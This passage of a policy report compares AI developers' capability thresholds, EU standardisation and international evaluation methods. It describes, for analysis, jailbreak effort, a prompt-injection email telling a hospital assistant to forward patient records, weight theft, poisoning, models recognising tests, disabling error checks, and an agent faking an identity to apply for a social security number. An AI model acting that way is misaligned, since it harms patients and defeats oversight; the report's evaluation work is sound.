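AI thresholds mostly describe what a model can do, without stating how those capabilities relate to the severity and likelihood of harm. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether a given tier for biological weapons represents as much risk as the same tier for automated AI research, even within one company. This is partly because the risks are hard to estimate. Airlines have decades of accident data, but nobody has a reliable rate for AI-assisted pandemics. Attackers also adapt to get around safety checks, a problem that doesn't arise with aircraft parts.

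The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds. OpenAI's come from version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, as METR quotes it, and Anthropic's come from the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Level | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
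| OpenAI: Critical | An expert, or nobody | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or carrying out the full production of a regulated or new biological one without human help | Not stated |
| Anthropic: non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and deploying it | Not stated |
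| Anthropic: novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Designing and deploying a new weapon without one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise need | The best AI models of 2023 |
| EU Code of Practice: tiers | The developer decides | The developer decides, but the tiers must be measurable | The developer decides |

The EU has not set any tiers of danger. Under the Code, a developer defines its own tiers for each systemic risk, bases them on capabilities, and includes at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. California's law also leaves the thresholds to the developer. Two companies can therefore put the same result in different tiers and both comply.

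Suppose a trial asks 100 biology graduates to work through every step of making and releasing a known poison, using a harmless substitute. Ten succeed with tools from 2021, and 40 succeed with a new model. The real poison could kill about 5,000 people. OpenAI would probably rate the model High, because its framework counts thousands of deaths as severe harm and the improvement over 2021 is large. Anthropic could reasonably decide that the model falls short of its threshold, because Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for harms such as destabilising global systems.

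Microsoft's framework also has a Critical level but defines it differently. If the model also greatly helped people with no scientific training to make and release the poison, Microsoft would rate it Critical. OpenAI would leave it at High, because its Critical level requires either a new threat or production without human help. A regulator who sorted reports by label would think Microsoft had found the more dangerous model.

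The baseline can change the answer as well. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, argues that a standard should state an acceptable level of risk and measure it against what would really happen without the AI system, since nothing is free of risk. This is sensible, but "without the AI system" is ambiguous once many models are available. Say that three successive models raise the graduates' success rate from 10% to 14%, then 18%, then 22%. Each adds only four points, so a developer that compares each model with the last could call all three acceptable. Compared with the 2021 baseline, the third model adds 12 points. A fixed baseline prevents this drift, although it gets harder to test against as old tools disappear.

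The gap is even wider for cyberattacks. Astra is in OpenAI's top tier for them, but Anthropic's policy has no separate cyber threshold. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and the automation of research. A European regulator would still expect a tier from Anthropic, because the Code lists cyber offence among the risks that signatories must assess. Under its policy, Anthropic will comply through separate documents where the law goes further.

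Developers also respond differently when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards during development if a model reaches its Critical threshold. Anthropic used to attach a fixed list of protections to each level and committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. If a model could help make novel weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to more uses. It recommends that the industry go further and adopt security that would stop even well-resourced attackers. Anthropic won't commit to that alone because it thinks the world could become less safe if one careful company paused while others carried on.

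The success rates, the participants' backgrounds and the comparison group are therefore more useful to a foreign government than a risk tier such as "High".

OpenAI has proposed a single measure for everyone. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, the company called for shared capability thresholds based on perplexity alongside other evaluations, with proof of adequate safeguards before a developer passes each one. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester takes the probability that the model gave to each word (or piece of a word) that actually came next, and calculates

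perplexity = exp(−average of the logarithms of those probabilities).

A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely words, so lower is better.

This number depends on the test text and on how a model divides words into pieces, so it may not be the common unit that the thresholds lack. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that relays TechCrunch. OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Even a flawless measure would capture only general ability, so it could help to decide when to test for dangers but couldn't replace the tests.

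### How EU law uses standards, and why they were late

In most countries, companies follow technical standards because customers or insurers expect it. The EU's New Legislative Framework for product safety gives some standards legal force. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn a legal requirement into a standard. Expert committees draft it and national bodies vote on it. If the Commission accepts the result, it publishes a reference to the document in the EU's Official Journal, and the document becomes a harmonised standard.

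A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must assume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. For example, a company that sells recruitment software could follow a harmonised standard on data quality. It could also use another method, but it would then have to argue from first principles that its data are good enough. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give this presumption. That standard helps an organisation manage its own objectives, while the AI Act protects other people's health, safety and rights, so a European committee has drafted a separate standard for quality management.

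The Commission first asked for the AI standards by April 2025. The committees missed the date, so companies faced duties in August 2026 without the documents meant to explain them. According to the law firm Cobalt, the harmonised standards, the systems for checking conformity and the Commission's guidelines were all still in development. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* also links the later postponement to this gap, saying that companies should have the standards before the requirements begin.

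Yoo sees the postponement as part of a wider political shift in which the EU, the UK and Australia began to put growth ahead of precaution. The missing standards made some delay hard to avoid, and the concern about growth made it easier to agree on a long one.

The delay came in the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. That was six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

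- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and migration
- 2 August 2028 for AI systems inside products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts

The Commission originally wanted the duties to start a set number of months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than these dates. Legislators instead chose a fixed timeline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but if the standards are late again, the duties will start before they are ready.

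These duties apply to uses of AI, not to frontier models as such. Providers of frontier models can rely on the Code of Practice until there is a harmonised standard for those models. The delay still shows the risk of making a law depend on an unfinished standard.

### Keeping standards up to date

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, while ISO normally reviews a standard every five years. Neither pace suits a legal duty, because models change too fast for a five-year review and a company can't easily plan around rules that change every month.

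Anthropic's changes to its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research show why a threshold can be hard to fix in advance. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force, but admitted that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would like. In April it clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" refers to the progress of AI itself and not to researchers' productivity. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, a doubled rate would mean an 81-fold improvement in a year. In July it added that the threshold isn't crossed if AI tools merely offset a slowdown elsewhere and overall progress stays constant. If a standards committee had made the February wording permanent, the standard would still contain those ambiguities.

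One solution is to divide a standard into modules with version numbers. A stable core would require a developer to name responsible people, test for listed dangers, keep records and act on the results. Separate annexes would contain the thresholds and baselines, and a committee could replace one annex without reopening the rest. This suits companies and courts fairly well if the law states which version applies. A court in 2029 could then judge a 2027 release by the annex in force at the time. The weak point is that if a law automatically adopts the newest version, an unelected committee can change a legal duty. The EU avoids this by publishing a reference to each accepted version, which makes updates somewhat slower. The EU's Court of Justice has also ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so judges can interpret them.

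A code of practice can provide interim guidance while a standard is unfinished. Experts drafted the EU's Code in under a year, and it already covers dangers that the older standards leave out. Following the Code helps a company demonstrate compliance, but it offers less certainty than a harmonised standard, which would bring a presumption of conformity. Companies that refuse to sign have even less certainty. An interim code should therefore have a planned end, such as a date by which the parts that worked go to a standards committee.

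Expiry dates force a committee to review its thresholds. For example, a threshold that compares models with the tools of 2021 might lapse after two years unless the committee renews it. But if the members can't agree on a replacement, companies would still have to test their models without a threshold to test them against. Companies that dislike a threshold would also have a reason to delay agreement. Both problems shrink if the committee must still act by the expiry date but the old threshold stays in force until a new one replaces it.

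Developers tie reassessment to changes in a model or its use rather than to fixed dates. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of improvements made after training. The interval had been three months, but Anthropic found that this rushed its testers and left them less time to improve their methods. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before it goes to customers, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

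Triggers are the easiest of these devices for companies to work with, because a company knows when it is about to release a model. They work best when outsiders can observe them. An auditor can confirm a release date, but effective compute depends on the developer's own estimate, and a developer could stop just short of a fourfold increase. A trigger should also lead to a new test rather than a new rule, because otherwise a company's duties could change halfway through training.

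Anthropic asks for less detail. Its recommendations call for "a strong argument" that a model won't cause catastrophe, rather than a list of controls. That wording can stay the same for years, but it leaves whoever judges the argument to decide whether it is strong enough. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, so it wants third parties to judge and countries to harmonise their standards of evidence. In September, OpenAI also called for international standards with shared definitions of high-quality evidence, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Until those definitions exist, a company can't know before a release whether its argument will be strong enough.

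A reasonable combination would keep the duty and the core steps stable, put thresholds in dated annexes, and apply a new annex only to models released some months after its publication. A regulator would need a separate emergency power for dangers that require faster action.

### What a crosswalk can and can't prove

A crosswalk lets a company reuse work that it did for one document to meet the requirements of another. West, Hubbard and Friedman, at the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, compared ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and Singapore's AI Verify under NIST's four functions. They found a good deal in common, and that the documents complement one another. But a heading such as "measure" is broad enough to include both a questionnaire and a month of laboratory trials. A crosswalk needs to go down to individual requirements, as in this extract:

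| Subject | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | EU Code of Practice | What the match hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Top management assigns roles (clause 5) | Executives take responsibility for decisions on AI risk (Govern 2.3) | The company defines responsibilities at all levels (Commitment 8) | Little |
| Acceptable risk | The organisation sets risk criteria (clause 6.1) | The organisation documents its risk tolerance (Map 1.5) | The developer defines measurable tiers (Measure 4.1) | Only the Code requires a measurable level |
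| Testing | The organisation documents how it verifies its systems (control A.6.2.4) | Regular evaluation for safety risks (Measure 2.6) | State-of-the-art evaluation of systemic risks (Measure 3.2) | The amount of elicitation |
| Independent review | Internal audit (clause 9.2) | Independent assessors, or internal experts who didn't build the system (Measure 1.3) | Outside evaluators, with exceptions (Appendix 3.5) | Whether a colleague counts as independent |
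| Incidents | A plan for informing users (control A.8.4) | Informing relevant parties, including affected communities (Manage 4.3) | A report to the AI Office by a deadline (Commitment 9) | Who finds out, and when |

A company could truthfully say that it meets every item in the table. The work it does on responsibility for one framework will nearly satisfy the others, but the requirements for independent review may match in only one direction. A developer that hires an outside evaluator to meet the EU Code has probably done enough for NIST's item, but one that relies on colleagues from another department meets NIST's item without meeting the Code's usual requirement. A crosswalk should therefore record whether each match works in both directions.

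Joining two crosswalks makes this error easy to miss. ISO's internal audit is a fair match for NIST's item, because NIST accepts internal experts, and NIST's item is a fair match for the Code's, because NIST also mentions independent assessors. Someone who followed both links would wrongly conclude that an internal audit satisfies the Code.

Standards and developers' frameworks also use the same terms with different meanings. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, "risk evaluation" in the ISO standards means comparing a result with the criteria for acceptable risk, while a "model evaluation" in a developer's framework is the test that produces the result. A crosswalk that matched terms by keyword would therefore list test scores where it should list the decision about whether the risk is acceptable. The definition of "risk" also varies between standards. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of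 uncertainty on objectives, while the medical-device standard ISO 14971 defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under the ISO 31000 definition, a company could assess a model that helps to make a pathogen and conclude that the main risk is a lawsuit, because it is assessing effects on its own objectives.

Each crosswalk entry also needs a version and a date. In May 2026 Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons. The earlier wording covered help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new wording requires that the model could replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic called this a clarification, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' policies. A model that greatly helps such a team but can't replace the specialist might cross only the old threshold, so a crosswalk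 made in April could be wrong by June.

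## Making safety test results comparable

A capability threshold can work in several countries only if institutes that test the same model get about the same score. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same set of school mathematics problems to Llama-3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The American institute reported 96.4% correct, and Singapore's reported 89.9%. The institutes shared their code and found that the differences came from limits on how much text the model could write and from how their software picked out its final answer. If the legal threshold had been 93%, these differences in testing would have put the model above it in the United States but below it in Singapore.

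### The Network and its guidance

The three institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China isn't a member, so an agreement within the Network is far from worldwide.

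The network's members have different reasons for taking part. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the American aim as practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* puts more weight on trust and shared understanding. Despite these differences, the members had agreed by February 2026 that evaluators should state their purpose in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and report how uncertain their results are.

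*Best Practice*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is much more detailed. It covers automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers, often using another language model known as a judge. The guidance is voluntary and intended for outside evaluators who use existing tests.

### How each step can change the score

Suppose institutes in London and Tokyo want to know whether a new model can find security flaws in software that hospitals use. Each plans to show the model short pieces of code and ask what is wrong with them.

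Testers in London and Tokyo start with the objective, meaning what they want to use the result for. If the London testers want to know how well the model serves an ordinary user, they will keep the default settings. If the Tokyo testers want to know what a skilled attacker could get out of the model, they will look for the settings that work best. Tokyo's score will probably be higher, but both scores could be correct.

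Next they define the construct, the exact ability they want to measure. "Finding security flaws" could mean noticing a flaw, explaining it, or writing code that exploits it. A model might notice 80% of flaws and exploit only 20%, so its score on a test that combined these tasks would depend on the proportion of each. The guidance recommends measuring such components separately.

Evaluators then choose a test. They should read some of the questions, check that the difficulty is right, and find out whether the model may have seen the questions in training. They should also look for a human baseline, because a score of 10% could be poor or impressive depending on how well experts do. The choice of test can matter more than any setting. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which one model solved about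 two-thirds of the hacking tasks in one collection and about a tenth of those in another.

The protocol is the full procedure for asking the questions and scoring the answers. Scoring should be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may vary if the aim is to find out what each model can do, since the same prompt may work better for some models than others.

The protocol also has to specify how to combine repeated attempts. If the model finds a flaw in three attempts out of ten, its average score for that flaw is 30%. It passes under pass@10, which requires at least one success in ten attempts, but fails under a majority rule. An attacker who can keep trying cares about pass@10, while a hospital checking its own code needs a model that succeeds reliably.

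During elicitation, evaluators adjust the prompts, how much the model reasons, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. They also decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. A refusal lowers the score but reveals little about what the model could do without safeguards.

According to the Network's guidance, one of the most common and consequential mistakes is to tune these settings on the same questions that produce the final score. The guidance suggests dividing the questions into three sets: two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. This prevents evaluators from fitting the settings to the scored questions, but it can make the score imprecise, because a test with 200 questions would leave only 40 to 60 for the final score. With 50 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error (the typical size of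 the error due to chance) of about seven percentage points. The guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a small test may need a different split.

The evaluators then write the code. They should give each version a number, keep the parts separate so they can replace one at a time, and document known limitations. Version numbers matter because a change in method can change the score, as when Singapore's mathematics score rose six points after the institutes corrected their methods.

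When running a safety test, evaluators need to record which company hosts the model and the model's version and settings. Two hosts can offer the same model under the same name, but one may have compressed its weights or limited how much text it can take in. Before the full run, evaluators should test a small batch of questions and compare the results with published scores. They should then keep complete logs of the full run.

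Debugging means reading those logs for problems that don't show in the average score. A model may have misunderstood the instructions, searched for the answers online or disabled the check meant to catch its errors. Evaluators then decide what to run again or exclude, and this can change the score a lot. If a model solves 54 out of 100 problems and ten of its failures are on broken problems, excluding those ten raises its score to 60%. The evaluators in London and Tokyo should therefore agree on grounds for exclusion before either team sees its results. The guidance recommends pre-registration, in which researchers decide on their approach before they collect data.

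### What the guidance leaves out

The guidance doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret a result. It also excludes six kinds of testing:

- red teaming and other attempts to get past a model's safeguards
- tests of agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps
- assessments that need a human expert to judge specialised work
- propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
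- human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with a model than without it
- open-world evaluations, an emerging field

Many dangers that worry governments fall under these exclusions. An agent test would show whether Astra can break into a practice hospital network. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons depend on how much a model helps people with basic training, and measuring that directly takes an uplift study. Propensity concerns whether a model will cause harm through its own behaviour. The Network's agreed guidance therefore mostly covers what a model can do when given a set of questions.

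Evaluators have some help on the other subjects. Many of the practices also suit agents, and the guidance refers readers to METR's protocol for testing agents and to suggestions on uplift studies from the research organisation RAND. But the ten members haven't yet agreed on detailed guidance of their own for these tests. They plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Some institutes have published their own advice in the meantime. Singapore's institute explains how to test a whole AI system rather than only the model inside it. France's institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources ask which results would change a decision, then run a light test to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

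Three other documents cover some of the same topics. The Network's guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary American document that also deals with automated tests. NIST AI 800-2 includes a section on analysing and reporting results, which the Network left out. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft of NIST AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026, and the Network still cited it as an initial draft in July.

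Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice has more legal weight than the NIST draft. As the Network points out in its guidance, the appendix requires evaluations to have internal validity (the score reflects what the model did rather than a fault in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (other evaluators can repeat the result). Following the Network's steps would help a developer meet these requirements.

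The proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8 would cover generative AI systems that take text and produce text. Its scope includes red teaming, according to BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, so it could fill one of the Network's gaps. The vote on whether to start the project closed on 10 June 2025, as ISS's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* records, and work began that September. The project was still at an early stage in June 2026, when ISO listed it as an approved work item with a working group draft that national bodies had not yet voted on.

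Singapore promoted the proposal at a committee meeting in April 2026. More than 35 national bodies attended, including those of China and the United States, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). ISO therefore gives other countries a way to agree on test methods with China, which the Network doesn't.

### What the joint exercises found

The mathematics gap in the 2024 pilot came from a mistake, and Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after the institutes fixed it. The same three institutes also ran SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions can't be answered from the text. This time they deliberately gave the model different instructions. The SQuAD2.0 results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

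| Institute | Instructions to the model | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Basic, with no examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic, with four examples | 77.5 |
| US | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

All three institutes could have used the same instructions under a common protocol, but they would have had to choose which ones. The American score is the best estimate of what the model can do, while the British one may be closer to what a casual user would get.

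All the Network's members except the United States took part in two further exercises in 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in ten languages of how well Mistral Large and Gemma 2 guard against harms ranging from privacy violations to violent crime. Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English.

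The exercise also compared those reviewers with a judge model. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Often the tested model gave a warning but helped anyway, and the judge accepted the response because of the warning. For example, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked about using it for a DNA test. The tested model mentioned legal concerns but also explained what the test would need. The judge rated this response acceptable, but the human reviewer didn't. If a judge makes more mistakes in Japanese than in French, a difference between the two languages' scores may come from the judge rather than the tested model.

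National law also affected the results. One question was meant to test whether a model would help violate copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian reviewers pointed out that the question was invalid in Canada, where the poem has been out of copyright since 2016. A shared test needs to state which country's law it assumes, because more careful translation wouldn't fix this problem.

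The third exercise tested agents. On tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the two judge models disagreed with human reviewers more often than in the earlier exercise, in up to 36% and 41% of cases depending on the language. Seah and colleagues also found that a weak model can look safe. One model scored eight points higher in Farsi than in English on the sensitive-information tasks. The Canadian reviewers think it struggled to follow malicious instructions in Farsi, and they expect models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

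The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran a separate set of hacking tests on two models. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) describes the AI Office's participation. The AI Office also supervises developers under the AI Act, so some of the people who may judge developers' tests have experience running them. The evaluators changed one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the tools made no significant difference overall. Doubling the amount of text the models could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes.

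That last result may not apply to a stronger model. Seah and colleagues warn that a low limit could hide what more capable models can do. The Network's later guidance cites British research in which larger budgets raised success rates on cyber tasks.

A higher temperature reduced one model's success rate and hardly affected the other's. The sensitive model is Model E in the detailed results but Model F in the list of key findings, so anyone who relied on that list would adjust the wrong model.

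### Telling a real difference from chance

Two institutes can follow the same protocol and still get different scores because each asks a limited number of questions. Suppose London scores a model at 62% and Tokyo scores it at 54%. Each has drawn 200 questions independently from the same large pool. For a score p on n independent questions,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200), or 3.4 points, for London and 3.5 points for Tokyo. The standard error of the difference is √(3.4² + 3.5²), or 4.9 points. Dividing the eight-point difference by 4.9 gives a z-score of about 1.6, below the threshold of about 2 that researchers conventionally use to treat a difference as more than chance. If both institutes were measuring the same ability in the same way, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

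If each institute had used 1,000 questions and got the same scores, the standard errors would be 1.5 and 1.6 points. The z-score would be about 3.6, and a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 3,000 comparisons. The institutes should then look for a difference in their methods. Asking more questions would not show which institute is right.

Suppose both countries' laws impose extra duties on any model that scores at least 60%. The table gives each score with its 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors on either side.

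| Questions per institute | London | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 62% (55–69%) | 54% (47–61%) |
| 1,000 | 62% (59–65%) | 54% (51–57%) |

If regulators look only at the main score, the model has extra duties in Britain and none in Japan. With 200 questions per test, that difference could be due to chance. The law could instead apply the 60% threshold to one end of the interval. Both 200-question tests would trigger the duties if the threshold applied to the top of the interval, and neither would if it applied to the bottom.

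These rules also give developers different incentives. If the rule uses the bottom of the interval, a developer can avoid the duties by running a small, imprecise test. If it uses the top, a small test is more likely to trigger the duties, so a developer with a safe model has a reason to pay for a larger one. The second incentive is better when the danger is severe.

Even with 1,000 questions, London can't be confident that the model is above 60%. It would need about 2,300 for the bottom of its confidence interval to reach the threshold. A legal threshold therefore needs a rule for handling uncertainty, a minimum number of questions and a standard for elicitation. If Tokyo's score was lower because Tokyo used a poor prompt, London's score is the better guide to what the model can do, as long as the model didn't cheat.

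The calculation changes if both institutes use the same 200 questions. An unusually hard set would lower both scores, so much of the luck in choosing questions cancels out. The formula for independent questions ignores this and overstates the uncertainty in the difference. A paired analysis compares the results question by question:

| | Tokyo: correct | Tokyo: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| London: correct | 104 | 20 |
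| London: wrong | 4 | 72 |

London's total is still 124 out of 200 (62%), and Tokyo's is 108 (54%). The institutes got the same result on 176 questions, so the difference in their scores comes from the other 24. The model succeeded on 20 of those only in London and on four only in Tokyo. If the institutes' methods were equally good, the 24 should split about evenly. The z-score is (20 − 4) / √(20 + 4), or about 3.3, which is strong evidence of a difference in method. With separate questions, the same scores could have been luck. The institutes can also look for the cause in the transcripts for those 24 questions.

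The paired analysis doesn't show how the model would do on other questions. NIST's AI 800-3 addresses this by separating accuracy on one set of questions from what it calls generalized accuracy. NIST analysed 22 models on three tests with statistical methods that also estimate how hard each question is. In many cases these methods gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current techniques.

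Repeating the same questions can't replace adding new ones. One collection in the joint hacking exercise had 40 tasks, and each model tried each task ten times. Those 400 attempts provide less information than single attempts at 400 independent tasks would, because a model that can't solve a task may fail it all ten times. The evaluators found that the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off.

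### When a test stops being valid

A common protocol makes safety test results from London and Tokyo easier to compare. But testers in both cities could get identical scores and still be wrong if the test doesn't measure the danger they care about.

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that their scores no longer separate them. The institutes in the 2024 pilot thought their mathematics and reading tests were probably saturated, but used them to practise working together. A very high score on a test of a dangerous ability is still evidence that the model can do the tasks, but it doesn't show how much more the model could do. A protocol can require evaluators to retire a test on a set date or at a set score, such as when three models pass 95%, but someone still has to write a harder one. Evaluators could run the old and new tests on the same models for a while, so that governments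 can see which score on the new test corresponds to a threshold of, say, 60% on the old one.

Results can also become outdated while the test remains sound, because someone may find a better prompt or build a tool that gets more out of the same model. A government that relies on a result should therefore know its date, the model version and the elicitation methods, and should ask for a new test when any of these is out of date.

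Contamination happens when a model has trained on the test questions or very similar ones, so its score partly reflects memory. Evaluators can reduce the risk by keeping questions or answers private. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*, NIST has started a voluntary programme that tests models on blind data, but the agency warned against reading too much into early results because the first version has few tasks.

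A paired analysis requires every institute to use the same questions, but each additional institute with a copy increases the risk of a leak. A reasonable compromise is for institutes to share some questions and keep others private. If a model does much better on the shared questions than on equally hard private ones, the shared questions may have leaked.

Faulty questions are easier to deal with. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved all 500 problems correctly could therefore still lose around 16 percentage points.

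The Network's hacking exercise had similar faults. The instructions for one task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of a faulty test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The tasks were still solvable, so the faults didn't necessarily cause all those failures, but the evaluators may have underestimated both models.

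A common protocol can fix much of this. Institutes can keep a shared list of broken questions, correct them and give the corrected test a new version number. If only the scoring was wrong, they can recalculate old results from the logs without running the model again.

Models that recognise a test pose a much harder problem. In the third joint exercise, an agent created a fake identity and used it to apply for an American social security number. It described the task as an exercise and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. The result can't show whether the agent would have refused a request it thought was real or was using the idea of a simulation as an excuse.

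Realistic tools can make a test harder to recognise, and a protocol can require evaluators to report when a model mentions the test. But the Network's guidance warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers don't yet have an established way to measure how often that happens. If a model behaves better because it recognises the test, every institute that follows the same protocol could get the same reassuring result. It would help if some institutes used different test environments, even though this would make their scores harder to compare.

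## Security testing and the containment of tests

Security testing has to deal with attackers who adapt, whereas the questions in a mathematics test stay the same. When a developer blocks one method of attack, attackers look for another, so a model that resisted every attack in May could fail in November even if nobody has changed it.

Persistence also improves an attacker's chances. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of attempts to get a model's help with hacking. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 300 of them has a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, of getting through at least once. An attacker who learns from each failure needs fewer attempts. A useful test result therefore includes how much effort an attack took, as well as whether it worked. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports such results from the UK AI Security Institute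 (AISI). Every system AISI tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass, but the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method for defeating a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

### The model, the weights and the deployed system

| Object of the test | What the testers try to do | Evidence | What makes it out of date |
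|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Misuse it despite its safeguards, or mislead it with manipulated inputs | How often attacks succeed and how much expert time they take | A new model version, safeguard or method of attack |
| The weights and infrastructure | Steal the weights, or tamper with them or the training data | How far the testers got, how soon staff noticed, and which flaws remain | A change in the developer's network, staff or suppliers |
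| The deployed system and its tools | Plant instructions in material the model reads, or abuse its permissions | Which unauthorised actions the system took and what damage they could do | A new tool, permission or source of data |

Suppose a hospital uses Astra to answer email and book appointments. Testers might find that the model almost always refuses to write malicious code, and a hospital abroad could use that result if it had the same version with the same safeguards. But someone could send the first hospital an email with hidden instructions to forward patients' records, an attack called prompt injection. The harm depends on what the hospital lets the model do, and the instructions achieve little if the model can't send anything outside the hospital.

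Anyone who stole Astra's weights could run the model without OpenAI's filters, so it would no longer matter how many hours it takes to defeat the filters. Foreign governments therefore have a strong interest in how well OpenAI protects the weights.

AI models can also help test infrastructure. AISI had several frontier models attack a staging copy of its own systems, which had the same defences as the live version. All the models found weaknesses worth fixing.

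### Four standards for AI security

EN 304 223, which the European standards body ETSI adopted on 8 December 2025, is the most complete of the new standards. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. The standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), contains 13 principles covering a system from design to disposal. Developers must test every model they release as part of a security assessment, but the standard only recommends independent testers. Where model weights could be confidential, it requires "proportionate protections" without specifying which attackers they should stop. A developer that could keep out a lone criminal but not a foreign intelligence service could therefore claim to comply.

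ISO/IEC 27090, *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*, is an international standard published on 14 October 2026. It is meant to help organisations of any size understand, detect and mitigate threats specific to AI. It contains information rather than requirements, so it is a weak basis for a certificate.

The US government's work is at an earlier stage. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an overlay adapts those controls to one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five overlays, covering generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The project got its present name on 20 October 2026, after the executive order on terminology, but its newest listed draft is a January outline for predictive AI. Of the five, the overlay for AI developers would matter most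 for frontier models.

The EU's draft standard prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), supports the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15(5) of the AI Act. It applies to high-risk systems, though developers of other systems can use it too. It covers data poisoning (corrupting the training data), model poisoning (corrupting pre-trained components), misleading inputs, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. It also has a chapter on testing, including what testers should assume an attacker knows.

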